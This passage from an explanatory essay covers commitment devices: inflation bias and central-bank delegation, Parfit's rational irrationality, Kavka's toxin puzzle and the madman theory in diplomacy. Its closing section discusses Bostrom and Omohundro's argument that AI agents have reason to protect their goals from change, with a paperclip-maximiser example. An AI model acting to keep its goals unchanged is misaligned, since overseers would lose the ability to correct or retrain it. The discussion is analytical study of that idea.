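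Let a be 1 and k be 2, and ignore shocks for now. If people expect no inflation and get none, output is normal and the loss is 4. But once wages are fixed, the central bank can lower the loss to 2 by creating 1 percent inflation, which raises output by 1 percent. People can work this out in advance, so they won't expect zero. If they expect 1 percent, the bank will choose 1.5 percent. The bank will choose the rate they expect only if that rate is 2 percent. Output is then normal, inflation is 2 percent and the loss is 8.

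The extra 2 points are the inflation bias, the excess inflation that arises when a policy maker cannot commit to keeping inflation low. In general, the bank takes πᵉ as given and chooses π so that a(π − πᵉ − k) + π = 0. When there are no shocks, people forecast correctly, so π equals πᵉ and inflation is ak, which is the size of the bias.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott identified the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) and compared it to building on a flood plain. A government may prefer that nobody builds there, but once the houses exist it will want to protect them with dams. People know this and build. Similarly, a central bank would like to promise zero inflation, but its promise is no more credible than the seller's threat to refuse anything below 54. Kydland and Prescott pointed out that the bank in their analysis takes the whole future into account, so it is not short-sighted.

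They proposed replacing the bank's judgement with rules. A law requiring zero inflation would remove the bias, but the bank could then do nothing about shocks. In the example, if the variance of the shocks is more than 8, such a law is worse for society than the inflation bias. Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, also doubts that anyone could write a law covering every shock in advance. For example, economists knew much better how to respond to an oil shock in the 1980s than in 1960.

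### The conservative central banker

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain from appointing a conservative central banker, who puts more weight on low inflation than society does.

Suppose the banker gives output a weight of a′ instead of a. People form their expectations before the shock, and the banker acts after seeing it. The banker's choice satisfies a′(π − πᵉ + ε − k) + π = 0. Averaging over the possible shocks gives πᵉ = a′k. Substituting this back gives

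π = a′k − a′ε/(1 + a′)

y = ε/(1 + a′)

A banker who puts a lower weight, a′, on output produces less inflation on average but also does less to protect output. Suppose a shock would reduce output by 2 percent. A banker with a weight of 1 raises inflation by one point, so output falls by 1 percent. A banker with a weight of 0.31 raises inflation by about half a point, so output falls by about 1.5 percent. A banker who cares only about inflation lets output fall by the full 2 percent.

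If the shocks have variance σ², society's expected loss is

ak² + (a′k)² + σ²(a + a′²)/(1 + a′)²

The first term arises because society wants more output than it gets on average, and no banker can change that. The second is the loss from average inflation, and the third is the loss from shocks. With a = 1, k = 2 and a variance of 4, the first term is 4.

| Banker's weight on output (a′) | Average inflation | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Total loss |
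|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society's) | 2% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.00 | 2.22 | 7.22 |
| 0.31 | 0.62% | 0.38 | 2.55 | 6.94 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

The best weight is about 0.31. Some conservatism always helps, because a small move away from society's weight reduces inflation a lot and barely affects the response to shocks. For example, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.9 reduces the loss from inflation by 0.76 and increases the loss from shocks by less than 0.01. But as long as there are shocks, the banker should not care only about inflation, so Rogoff's ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on it. The banker's priorities should be closer to society's when shocks are larger. If the standard deviation of the shocks were 6 instead of 2, the best weight would be about 0.66.

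Like the seller who appoints a patient delegate, society will sometimes disagree with its banker later. Rogoff notes that once wages are set, the US Congress may sincerely want lower interest rates than the conservative banker allows. It should still reappoint the banker, because people would otherwise expect more inflation next year.

People also need to know what the banker wants. The economist Matthew Canzoneri objected that they can never be certain. Rogoff replied that they don't have to be, as long as society can choose from groups whose members are more likely to be conservative. People can judge a candidate's likely priorities from their career, past statements and friendships with other bankers.

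Rogoff's conservative banker differs from society in priorities, not in time preference. In Rogoff's model, nothing the banker does this year affects next year, so a banker with a discount factor (δ) of 0.5 would choose the same inflation as one with a δ of 0.99. Barro and Gordon make the same point about their own model when the bank has no reputation to protect.

### Paying the banker to keep inflation low

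Society could instead appoint someone who shares its priorities and tie that person's pay to inflation. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that such a contract can remove the inflation bias without distorting the response to shocks.

In the example, the contract would impose a penalty that adds 4 to the banker's loss for each percentage point of inflation, so the banker minimises (y − 2)² + π² + 4π. The penalty cancels the temptation to create surprise inflation, so people expect zero inflation. Because the penalty is the same for each extra point, it doesn't change how much the banker adjusts inflation after a shock. Society's expected loss is 6, compared with 6.94 under the best conservative banker, and no other policy could lower it further without fooling people.

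Designing the contract takes more information than the example suggests, because the designers must know how large the temptation is. *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* adds that a penalty based only on inflation is no longer enough if the banker doesn't share society's preferences.

### When patience matters

A banker's discount factor matters when this year's inflation affects later years, for example through the bank's reputation. Suppose people believe the bank's announced inflation target as long as the bank keeps to it. If the bank creates more inflation than they expected, they stop trusting it for a year and expect the inflation rate it would choose with no reputation to protect.

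Let D be that rate and p the target. In Barro and Gordon's model, the gain from cheating is proportional to (D − p)². The cost comes a year later and is proportional to D² − p², so the bank multiplies it by its discount factor, δ. People will believe the target only if the cost is at least as large as the gain. At the lowest believable target the two are equal, and dividing both by D − p gives D − p = δ(D + p), or

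p = D(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

If D is 10 percent, a bank with a δ of 0.5 can keep inflation at 3.3 percent, and a bank with a δ of 0.9 can keep it at about 0.5 percent. Rogoff therefore suggested that society could benefit from appointing a banker with an unusually low discount rate, and that long terms of office might have a similar effect. A long term gives the banker more reason to care about what happens in five or ten years, though it doesn't make the banker more patient.

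A patient banker makes a good equilibrium possible but can't ensure that people reach it. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, points out that models of reputation have many equilibria, including one in which nobody ever trusts the bank. Millions of people would somehow have to settle on the same rule for when to stop trusting the bank.

### Mash's patient central banker

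Patience can also help without any reputation. Mash (2000), in *The Time Inconsistency of Monetary Policy with Inflation Persistence*, introduced the patient central banker, who discounts the future less than society does but shares its priorities in other ways. The argument requires inflation to be persistent, meaning that some of this year's inflation carries over into the next:

πₜ = λπₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)πᵉₜ + γyₜ + εₜ

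Here λ measures persistence, γ is the effect of output on inflation, and the shock now raises inflation directly. If λ is zero, past inflation has no effect, as in Rogoff's model. If λ is 1, expectations have no effect, so the bank has no commitment problem. Mash studies the values in between, and cites simulations of the British economy that use 0.75 and 0.8, but also US research that questions how much persistence matters.

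Suppose λ is 0.75 and γ is 0.2. A banker who raises output this year also leaves higher inflation for next year. Lowering expected inflation by one point from the year before requires output to be 0.75/0.2 = 3.75 percent below normal for a year. An impatient banker gives this future loss of output less weight and is more willing to create the inflation. People know this, so they expect more inflation.

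Mash's formula for average inflation shows when the discount factor matters. If society wants output to be g above normal and gives inflation a weight of K, average inflation is

g[λ(1 − δ) + α(1 − λδ)] / [γK(λ + α)]

where δ is the banker's discount factor and α is the positive solution of

α = γ²K + δλ²α(1 + α)/(λ + α)²

If λ is zero, the first formula reduces to g/(γK), and δ disappears. In Mash's simulations, society wants output to be 3 percent above normal, K is 1, and society's discount rate is 3 percent a year. Without persistence, average inflation would be 15 percent, however patient the banker was. When λ is 0.75, it depends on the banker's discount rate:

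| Banker's discount rate | Average inflation |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0% |
| 3% (same as society's) | 1.1% |
| 0% | 0.7% |

A conservative banker with society's discount rate would have to weight inflation almost twice as heavily as society does to bring average inflation down to 0.7 percent.

Patience also improves the response to shocks. A banker with society's preferences reduces excess inflation too slowly, because people's expectation of a slow response makes inflation harder to bring down. In the simulations, about 82 percent of excess inflation remains after a year under this banker, compared with 81 percent under a banker who doesn't discount the future and 78 percent under the best binding rule. Patience reduces the loss from shocks by less than 1 percent, so almost all of its benefit in this example comes from lower average inflation.

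Mash reports that cutting the banker's discount rate from 3 percent to zero removes more than half of the loss under discretion, which the formulas imply is the loss beyond that under the best binding rule. A patient banker does better than a conservative one when λ is above about 0.7, and a banker who is both does better than either. Mash measures these outcomes using society's own discount rate.

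The best banker in these simulations would value the future more than the present. Mash rules this out as unrealistic, so the lowest discount rate considered is zero.

The reverse case is an impatient government. Politicians worried about the next election may discount the future much more than society does. If they control monetary policy, average inflation will be higher and the response to shocks worse. In the example, a government with a discount rate of 20 percent produces almost three times as much inflation as one that shares society's rate of 3 percent. Mash adds that a government's discount rate may vary over the electoral cycle. This is a reason to hand monetary policy to an independent bank even if its officials are only as patient as everyone else. Mash quotes the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, who called a long time horizon "perhaps the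 principal raison d'etre" for independence.

Patience can also make things worse. If a temporary rise in output tends to fade slowly, a patient banker gives more weight to its later benefits and is more tempted to create one through surprise inflation. Mash left open what happens when both output and inflation persist, so the case for a patient banker depends on inflation being the more persistent of the two.

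### Does delegation only move the problem?

A government that cannot commit to low inflation may also be unable to commit to leaving its central banker alone. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum (1995) argued that contracts with central bankers do not remove the commitment problem but "merely relocate it". Once wages are set, the government wants more inflation, so it has no reason to enforce the contract's penalty for inflation. It could also compensate the banker for the penalty, perhaps secretly, much as the seller could pay her delegate to accept a low offer.

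Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, put this objection into a formal model. The government announces a penalty for inflation, people form their expectations, and the government can then change the penalty. Changing it costs the government c times the square of the change. With the numbers used earlier and no shocks, average inflation is

2/(1 + 4c)

If changing the penalty is free, inflation is 2 percent, as it would be without delegation. If c is 1, it falls to 0.4 percent. It reaches zero only if the cost is infinite.

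Jensen also found that delegation can make it harder to keep inflation at zero through reputation. In the example, a government acting alone needs a δ of at least 0.5 to do this, while one that delegates needs at least 0.83 when c is 1. The cost of changing the penalty reduces the temptation to break a promise, but it weakens the deterrent even more, because it also keeps inflation lower after trust is lost.

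Rotondi (2000), in a reply also called *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, reports several responses. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini argue that changing the institution needs to be costly only until existing wage contracts run out. Alberto Alesina points out that dismissing a conservative banker is harder than breaking a promise about inflation. Rotondi adds that Jensen's model leaves out the banker's own reputation, which can make delegation credible even when the government's costs are not prohibitive. *Delegation of Monetary Policy* finds that a suitable combination of announced and actual incentives can let economies with high discount rates achieve zero inflation when they otherwise couldn't.

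The penalty needed to deter a government from overruling the central banker depends on the state of the economy. Suppose society has appointed the banker with a weight of 0.31, and people expect inflation of 0.62 percent. In a year without a shock, overruling the banker would reduce society's loss by about 1. If a shock lowers output by 2 percent, overruling would reduce the loss by about 3. A government facing a fixed penalty of 2 would therefore overrule the banker during a slump but not in an ordinary year. People would anticipate this and expect somewhat more inflation.

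Rogoff thought such costs were realistic in the United States, where changing the law requires committee hearings and debate, which people who would lose from inflation can use to delay the change. But he also took seriously the view that a central bank is a "mere veil" that the government will remove whenever the two really disagree. Jensen's formula partly supports both views, because delegation does nothing if the government can undo it at no cost, but even a moderate cost removes most of the inflation bias.

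McCallum also questioned whether the problem exists. A central bank does not have to give in to the temptation each year, and an independent one could stop trying to push output above normal. The inflation bias would then disappear, however conservative or patient the bank's officials were. Mash notes that, from outside, low inflation under such a bank could look much the same as low inflation under a patient banker.

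### What happened when central banks became independent

Governments adopted these ideas quickly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) describes how reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and the design of the European Central Bank, drew on this research. Forder's sceptical review, *The fallacies of central bank independence* (2022), calls the change an "extraordinarily rapid global revolution".

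The best-known evidence comes from a 1993 study by Alesina and Lawrence Summers of 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks. It averaged between 7 and 9 percent in New Zealand, Italy and Spain, whose central banks were among the least independent. Alesina and Summers found no clear relationship between independence and growth or unemployment.

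The Royal Swedish Academy sees such results as support for the theory, since independence seems to lower inflation without raising average unemployment. The results fit Rogoff's version less well, however. In the example, the best conservative banker makes output about 50 percent more variable than a banker with society's priorities does, but Alesina and Summers did not find that independence made economies less stable. Independent banks may have done something other than put more weight on inflation, such as stopping trying to push output above normal or taking a longer view.

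The comparison also can't show that independence caused low inflation, because countries where people particularly dislike inflation may both protect their central banks and elect governments that keep prices stable. Adam Posen argued in 1995 that independence works only when a group, usually the financial industry, is willing to defend it. As Rotondi reports, Posen found no support for the idea that independence makes promises to reduce inflation more credible, though Alesina disputed the findings. *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* (Cargill 2016) challenges the conventional view that independent banks produce better results. *Should Central Banks Be Independent?* (Hendrickson 2026) argues that the research is more nuanced than public debate suggests and that much depends on how economists define independence. A bank can be independent in law while its officials do what the government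 wants.

Evidence on political pressure avoids some of these difficulties because it compares the same country at different times. The economist Thomas Drechsel collected records of personal contacts between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon, who pressed the Fed to lower interest rates before the 1972 election, had 160, while Bill Clinton had six. Drechsel estimated that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's would eventually raise prices by around 8 percent, without clearly increasing output. This is what the theory of inflation bias predicts, although the estimate relies heavily on Nixon's presidency to identify political pressure.

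### Pressure on central banks in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, President Donald Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. He cited allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Fed governors can serve for up to 14 years, but such long terms help them focus on the long run only if the president can't remove them early.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court held that presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies at will, despite laws requiring a cause, and discarded a precedent from 1935 (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). It made an exception for the Federal Reserve and let Cook stay in office while she contests her dismissal. According to the Associated Press' *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (2026), the court gave the Fed a measure of independence but did not define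 how much.

The ruling bears directly on the argument between Jensen and his critics. For now, a Fed governor is much harder for a president to dismiss than the head of another agency, so delegation still has the protection that Persson, Tabellini and Alesina relied on. But that protection depends on what counts as sufficient cause for dismissal. If a president could remove governors by making allegations against them, overruling the Fed would become easier, and people setting wages would have reason to expect more inflation even before anyone was dismissed.

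Governments can also pressure a central bank without dismissing anyone. KBC Bank's *ECB Independence Under Political Pressure* (2026) discusses a proposal by the French presidential candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon that the Banque de France cancel the French government bonds it holds or convert them into interest-free perpetual bonds. Irwin's *Two words that worry global central bankers the most* (2026) reports that central bankers fear an era of "fiscal dominance", in which the government's need to finance its debts determines monetary policy.

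Large debts also increase the inflation bias, because unexpected inflation reduces the real value of what the government owes. Barro and Gordon calculated that in 1981, when the US federal debt was about $1 trillion, each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. The more a government owes, the more conservative or patient its central banker has to be to keep inflation at the same level.

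## Can it be rational to make yourself irrational?

The delegates and central bankers in the cases so far have unusual preferences, but they act sensibly on them. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people can also gain by being less rational, as long as others can see it. A threat works only on someone who can receive it, understand it and do what the threatener wants, so anyone who visibly can't do one of these things is a poor target. For example, a kidnapper gains nothing by sending a ransom note to someone whose letters never arrive. Schelling therefore counted a hearing aid and a reliable postal service among the components of rationality, and pointed out that people can give them up.

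Irrationality can also make a person's own threats credible. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, recalls Schelling's later examples of an anarchist fanatic and patients in mental hospitals. They get their way because others believe they really would kill themselves.

### A robber and a drug

Derek Parfit developed this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a case called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who will take at least 15 minutes to arrive. The robber threatens to start shooting the owner's children, one by one, unless he gets the gold from the owner's safe within five minutes. The owner then drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and so would like them killed. When the robber tortures him,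 he says that he is in agony and asks for more. Nothing will now make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee.

Parfit's argument runs as follows:

1. If the owner hands over the gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family, because they could describe his car to the police.
2. If the owner refuses while he is sane, the robber will probably kill one child to show that he is serious.
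3. If the owner is visibly out of his mind, threats and torture won't open the safe. He is also less likely to note the car's number, so the robber has less reason to kill him.
4. The drugged owner might hurt his family himself, but this risk is small because he has no gun and the drug soon wears off.
5. Taking the drug therefore gives the family its best chance, and it is rational to take it.
6. While the drug lasts, the owner acts irrationally.
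7. So it can be rational to cause oneself to act irrationally.

Parfit calls this rational irrationality. (The economist Bryan Caplan uses the phrase for something different: voters holding comforting false beliefs because one mistaken vote costs them almost nothing.)

Whether taking the drug is the owner's best choice depends on the details. If his wife also knew how to open the safe, the robber could threaten her instead. If the robber thought the owner was pretending, he might shoot a child to find out. But Parfit needs only one case in which the drug is the best choice. Few philosophers deny that there could be one, but they disagree about step 6.

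### What the drug changes

The robber threatens harm that is five minutes away, so an owner who cared only about the next few seconds would ignore him. But this would take extraordinary impatience. Suppose the owner values his children's lives 1,000 times as much as the gold. He would keep the gold only if his δ over five minutes were below 0.001. With a δ that low, saving his children's lives an hour from now would matter less to him than a penny today.

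Even caring only about the present would not protect the owner from torture, because the pain is immediate and he would open the safe at once to stop it. The drug protects him because what he does no longer depends on what he cares about. He still says that he loves his children and that he is in agony, but neither leads him to give in. This loss of control explains most of the drug's effect. It would work whether the harm came in a second or in a year, whereas the shopkeeper's impatience protected her only against delayed harm.

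Losing control also has a drawback, because the owner can't respond to good offers either. If the robber decided to leave and only needed someone to unlock the back door, the owner would be no help.

### Are the later acts rational?

Parfit thinks that lasting motives can work like the drug. In another of his examples, Kate is a writer who believes that only her own happiness makes her life go well. But her strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible, so she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. By her own standards, working so hard is irrational. Yet if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall, so weakening the desire would also be irrational. Kate benefits from her ambition even if nobody else knows about it, so her case is not strategic.

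Parfit holds that acting on a motive can be irrational even if it is rational to acquire the motive and irrational to get rid of it. While the robber is in the house, it would be irrational for the owner to cure himself, but it is still irrational for him to beg someone to shoot his children.

The philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two kinds of people. Straightforward maximisers do whatever is best for themselves at each moment, so they break an agreement whenever doing so benefits them. Constrained maximisers keep agreements with those they expect to do the same, even when they could gain by cheating.

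Suppose two partners each earn 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 4 and the other gets nothing. When everyone can tell which kind of person they are dealing with, constrained maximisers earn 3 with each other and straightforward maximisers never earn more than 1. Gauthier showed that constrained maximisers can still do better when people sometimes misjudge each other. With these payoffs and equal numbers of each kind, they do better as long as they recognise each other more than twice as often as a straightforward maximiser fools them.

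Parfit could agree with this much, but Gauthier also held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. On this view, someone who keeps a promise against their own interests because of such a disposition makes no mistake, and becoming trustworthy does not make a person irrational.

In Parfit's main counterexample, two people are on a desert island. One always carries out his threats, and has a bomb that could destroy the island. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to set it off. The victim then makes himself into someone who ignores all threats, and lets the bomber see this. The change is sensible because the bomber would gain nothing by threatening him again. One day, however, the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The victim refuses, knowing what will happen, and they both die.

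If it were always rational to act on a rational disposition, this refusal would be rational. Parfit thinks it plainly isn't, since it is disastrous for the victim and better for no one. Parfit (2001) repeats the objection and answers the defence that people would do better if they believed such acts were rational. He replies that a belief can be useful without being true, so its benefits are no evidence that the acts are rational.

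### Deterrence and the toxin

Two cases by the philosopher Gregory Kavka test these views. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), a nation can probably prevent a terrible attack, but only if it sincerely intends to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many innocent people and achieve nothing. Kavka was mainly interested in the morality of this, and argued that it could be right to form the intention even though it would be wrong to carry it out. A good and rational leader might be unable to form this intention, and might then have reason to become a worse person.

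On Parfit's view, similarly, it is rational to become someone who would retaliate, but irrational to retaliate. Gauthier at first disagreed, arguing in 1984 that if adopting the policy was rational, so was carrying it out. He gave this up in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he argued that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves one better off than one would have been without the plan. Keeping a promise can pass this test, because the promise may have brought benefits that outweigh the burden of keeping it. Carrying out a failed threat does not pass, because one would have been better off never making it.

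Gauthier's later view therefore also condemns refusing the coconut, since the victim was better off as a slave than dead. But on this view a rational leader's threats are not credible if carrying them out would leave the leader worse off, so the leader would still need something like Parfit's drug. So would the seller who plans to refuse anything below 54, because carrying out the plan would leave her no better off than if she had never made it.

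In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Kavka imagines a billionaire who offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine will read your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. The rules forbid tricks such as hypnosis or hiring someone to punish you if you don't drink.

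By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink. Kavka concluded that what we can intend depends on our reasons for the act, and that a reward for the intention alone is not enough. Becoming more or less patient wouldn't help. An extremely impatient person might hardly mind being ill later, but would still have no reason to drink.

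Gauthier's later view implies that you should drink, because $1 million and a day of illness is better than neither. Someone who reasons this way can form the intention and collect the money without any drug. Parfit's view implies that drinking is irrational, though it would be worth a great deal to be the kind of person who would do it. If rationality is supposed to make people's lives go well, the toxin case is the hardest one for Parfit, since people who accept Gauthier's view get richer. But Gauthier has to say that drinking is rational even though it is harmful and the money is already in the bank. Parfit's distinction between a useful disposition and a rational act avoids that conclusion, and it explains the robbery more naturally.

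### Anger as a commitment

People don't usually have a drug available, but they do get angry. The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), argued that emotions can commit people to things they would not do after calculating calmly.

In Frank's example, Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Jones could get it back by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about money, he can steal it safely. If he knows that Jones would be furious and go to court at any cost, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones never loses the $300.

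When Jones's temper fails to deter a theft, he loses $300 instead of $200, so it saves him money only if it prevents more than a third of the thefts he would otherwise suffer. Jones also can't set his anger aside whenever it becomes inconvenient. If he could, Smith would have no reason to fear it.

Hirshleifer applied the same reasoning to promises. Someone who feels affection or gratitude may share a gain they could have kept, so others can safely help such a person first. In both cases, the emotion has to depend on what the other side does. Jones's anger deters Smith because Smith can avoid it by leaving the briefcase alone.

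Frank also connected emotions with time preference. Cheating often brings a reward now and a damaged reputation later, so present-biased people are tempted by it even when they know it will harm them. Guilt is unpleasant immediately, so a person who feels guilty about cheating may behave like someone more patient, although their δ is the same. Anger can have the opposite effect, because revenge is satisfying now and many of its harmful consequences come later.

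None of this works unless others can recognise the emotion. Frank pointed to blushing, tone of voice and facial expressions that are difficult to produce on purpose. These signs are imperfect, so the mimics that Heller and Mohlin describe are still possible. McManus cites laboratory studies in which negotiators won concessions by showing anger or by changing unpredictably between emotions. A good actor could do the same, so these results show that apparent anger can help, but not that people need to feel it.

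### The madman theory

In a 1959 lecture, the strategist Daniel Ellsberg asked how a leader could make a believable threat to start a war that would be ruinous for both sides. McManus describes Ellsberg's two answers. The leader could seem to have unusual preferences, such as not minding the losses of war, and act consistently on them. Or the leader could seem unpredictable, so that opponents thought there was at least a 1 percent chance of anything. Suppose an opponent would lose 5 by giving in and 1,000 in a war. A 1 percent chance of war is then an expected loss of 10, so the opponent should give in even though the threat is almost certainly a bluff.

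Ellsberg told McManus that he meant this as a warning about how America's enemies might behave. Fortune (2026) similarly notes that observers used the idea to explain apparently irrational behaviour before some leaders adopted it as a strategy. The best-known example is Richard Nixon, who told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. Nixon called this the "Madman Theory".

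McManus argues that the effect depends on the kind of madness people see in a leader. They may think the leader has extreme preferences or doesn't weigh consequences at all, and they may think this is true on only some issues or on all of them. The table shows the leader McManus uses to illustrate each combination.

| | Only on some issues | On everything |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme preferences | Adolf Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis | Saddam Hussein |
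| Failure to weigh consequences | Nikita Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis | Muammar al-Qaddafi |

McManus expects extreme preferences to help most when they concern a single issue, and then only in bargaining over that issue. In 1938, other governments at first believed that Hitler was obsessed with uniting Germans in one country. A leader with such an obsession makes frightening threats but seems possible to satisfy. A leader with very little concern for the future would not have this advantage, because time preference affects every issue. The impatience that made the leader's threats of war credible would also make promises of peace less credible.

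These four cases illustrate the argument but can't test it, since many other things affected the outcomes. *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2020) reports a broader statistical study, with corrected results. It measures leaders' reputations for madness from news reports and compares them with later disputes in which one state threatened or used force against another. Such reputations are rare. According to McManus's *Perhaps Putin thinks acting crazy is a good strategy*, in Good Authority, the press accused fewer than 8 percent of leaders in office between 1986 and 2010 of insanity, and fewer than 2 percent regularly.

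Other states were more likely to start disputes with leaders who had a reputation for madness, which suggests that seeming mad did not deter attacks. The study has 62,384 observations, each of which records whether one leader started a dispute with another in a given year. The average chance of a dispute was 0.7 percent. For a pair with that average chance, McManus's estimates imply an increase to about 1.1 percent if the potential target has a slight reputation for madness, and to about 6 percent if the reputation is strong. The larger figure depends heavily on a few leaders. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations with the most influence on the results.

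McManus also examined 759 disputes to see whether targets gave in or responded with force or threats of their own. On average, they responded 42 percent of the time. The estimates imply that a strong reputation for madness for the leader who began the dispute raises the rate from this average to about 59 percent. But only about 14 of the disputes began with such a leader, and this effect disappears when McManus averages reputations over five or ten years, although the effect on who becomes a target remains.

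A slight reputation for madness did seem to help in these disputes when the leader's country had less than about 40 percent of the two sides' combined military power. (The original article linked this benefit to strong military power because of a coding error.) A president of the United States would rarely get this benefit, because the country almost always has the stronger army.

### Pretending to be mad and keeping promises

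A leader can pretend to be mad, just as the seller could pretend to be patient, but it is difficult to do this convincingly. McManus cites research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon, Khrushchev and the leaders of North Korea all failed to convince opponents that they were mad enough to carry out their nuclear threats.

Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, give three reasons why the madman strategy tends to fail, one of which is that a leader who sometimes responds to bad consequences will not seem mad. For example, Donald Trump withdrew his most extreme tariffs after markets fell in April 2025, and some people on Wall Street reportedly began to say that he "always chickens out".

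Erratic behaviour is also hard to interpret. In 1969, Nixon raised the alert level of some US nuclear forces, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. Soviet leaders noticed the alert but didn't know what it meant, and may have thought it concerned their border conflict with China. Parfit's robber could interpret the owner's behaviour because he was in the room and knew what he wanted the owner to do.

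The most serious problem is that a leader who seems capable of anything also seems capable of breaking a promise. Giving in to a threat makes sense only if it stops the harm. Seitz and Talmadge point out that Canada renegotiated its trade agreement with the United States in Trump's first term, and that he reopened the new one in his second. Canadian officials therefore have less reason to make further concessions. McManus reaches a similar conclusion from the statistics. In the disputes, a strong reputation for madness did more harm when the leader's country was more powerful, as one would expect if opponents feared that the country would attack them later whatever they agreed to now.

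Some research is more favourable to the strategy. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments and found that seeming mad brought limited advantages against foreign opponents but had significant drawbacks at home, which could weaken those advantages. According to the Center for the National Interest's *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory* (2026), the historian James Boys argued in a 2026 book on Nixon and Trump that calculated irrationality can terrify opponents into submission but carries enormous risks.

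There is also evidence that leaders who seem mad are harder to coerce. Li (2025), in *Understanding the effect of madman leaders on economic sanctions*, studied all sanctions that the United States, the United Nations or the European Union imposed between 1989 and 2012. After matching similar cases, Li found that leaders with a reputation for madness were less likely to back down. Li suggests that they wanted to protect this reputation, which would be a calculated reason to resist. But all of these leaders were already under sanctions, so their reputations had not made the other side give up and leave, which is what the drug did for Parfit's homeowner.

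## Do these cases refute the claim that agents protect their goals?

Parfit's homeowner loses control for a few minutes but never stops loving his children, whereas the seller who raises her own δ changes what she wants. Her choice seems to contradict goal-content integrity, the claim that almost any agent has reason to keep its final goals unchanged.

Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against what it originally wanted.

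An agent can protect its goals without valuing them for their own sake. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips may have no preference about which goals it should have, but it would still protect this one because a future self with the goal of making thumbtacks would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom considers this reason even more fundamental than the reason to survive, at least for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops if another continues with the same goals.

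Neither writer thought the argument always holds. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) expected "almost all systems" to protect their utility functions and discussed some that would not. Together, the two writers describe four kinds of exception.

Two of these cases involve other people. In the first, an agent may adopt a new goal, such as keeping its word or taking revenge, so that others will trust or fear it. Bostrom adds that agents able to change their goals openly could do so to enforce deals with one another. In the second, others may care what an agent wants, which gives it a reason to change its goals to please or frustrate them.

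The other two cases would apply even to an agent alone. An agent may have goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate. Bostrom suggests this may be one reason people decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to love the child for its own sake even if they don't particularly like children now. An agent may also delete part of a complicated utility function to save storage if that part is unlikely ever to affect a decision.

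### Where the argument holds and where it fails

A little algebra shows why other people matter so much. Suppose an agent can choose its later self's preferences, and the later self then chooses from a fixed list of acts. Let u(a, e) be the value, by the agent's original preferences, of the outcome when the later self does a and everyone else does e.

If the agent keeps its preferences, its later self picks the act with the highest value of u. Call this act a*. With any other preferences, its later self picks some act b from the same list. Since nothing on the list is better than a*,

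u(a*, e) ≥ u(b, e)

Keeping the original preferences is therefore at least as good as changing them. If the agent doesn't know what others will do, keeping them is still at least as good on average, as long as the probabilities of others' actions don't depend on the agent's preferences.

The proof fails when others respond to the agent's preferences, because e is then different on the two sides. Suppose they do e₀ if the agent keeps its preferences and e₁ if it changes them. Let a₀ and a₁ be the best acts in each case by the original preferences, and let b be what the changed agent does. Its gain from changing is

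[u(a₁, e₁) − u(a₀, e₀)] − [u(a₁, e₁) − u(b, e₁)]

The first bracket is the benefit of the different treatment. The second is the loss from acting on the wrong preferences, which is never negative. A change is worthwhile only if the benefit is larger than the loss.

The seller who makes herself patient gains 39 on the sale. If her patience later makes her wait a year for 50 instead of taking 40 immediately, that choice costs her 27.5 and reduces her overall gain to 11.5. A second choice like this would leave her with an overall loss of 16.

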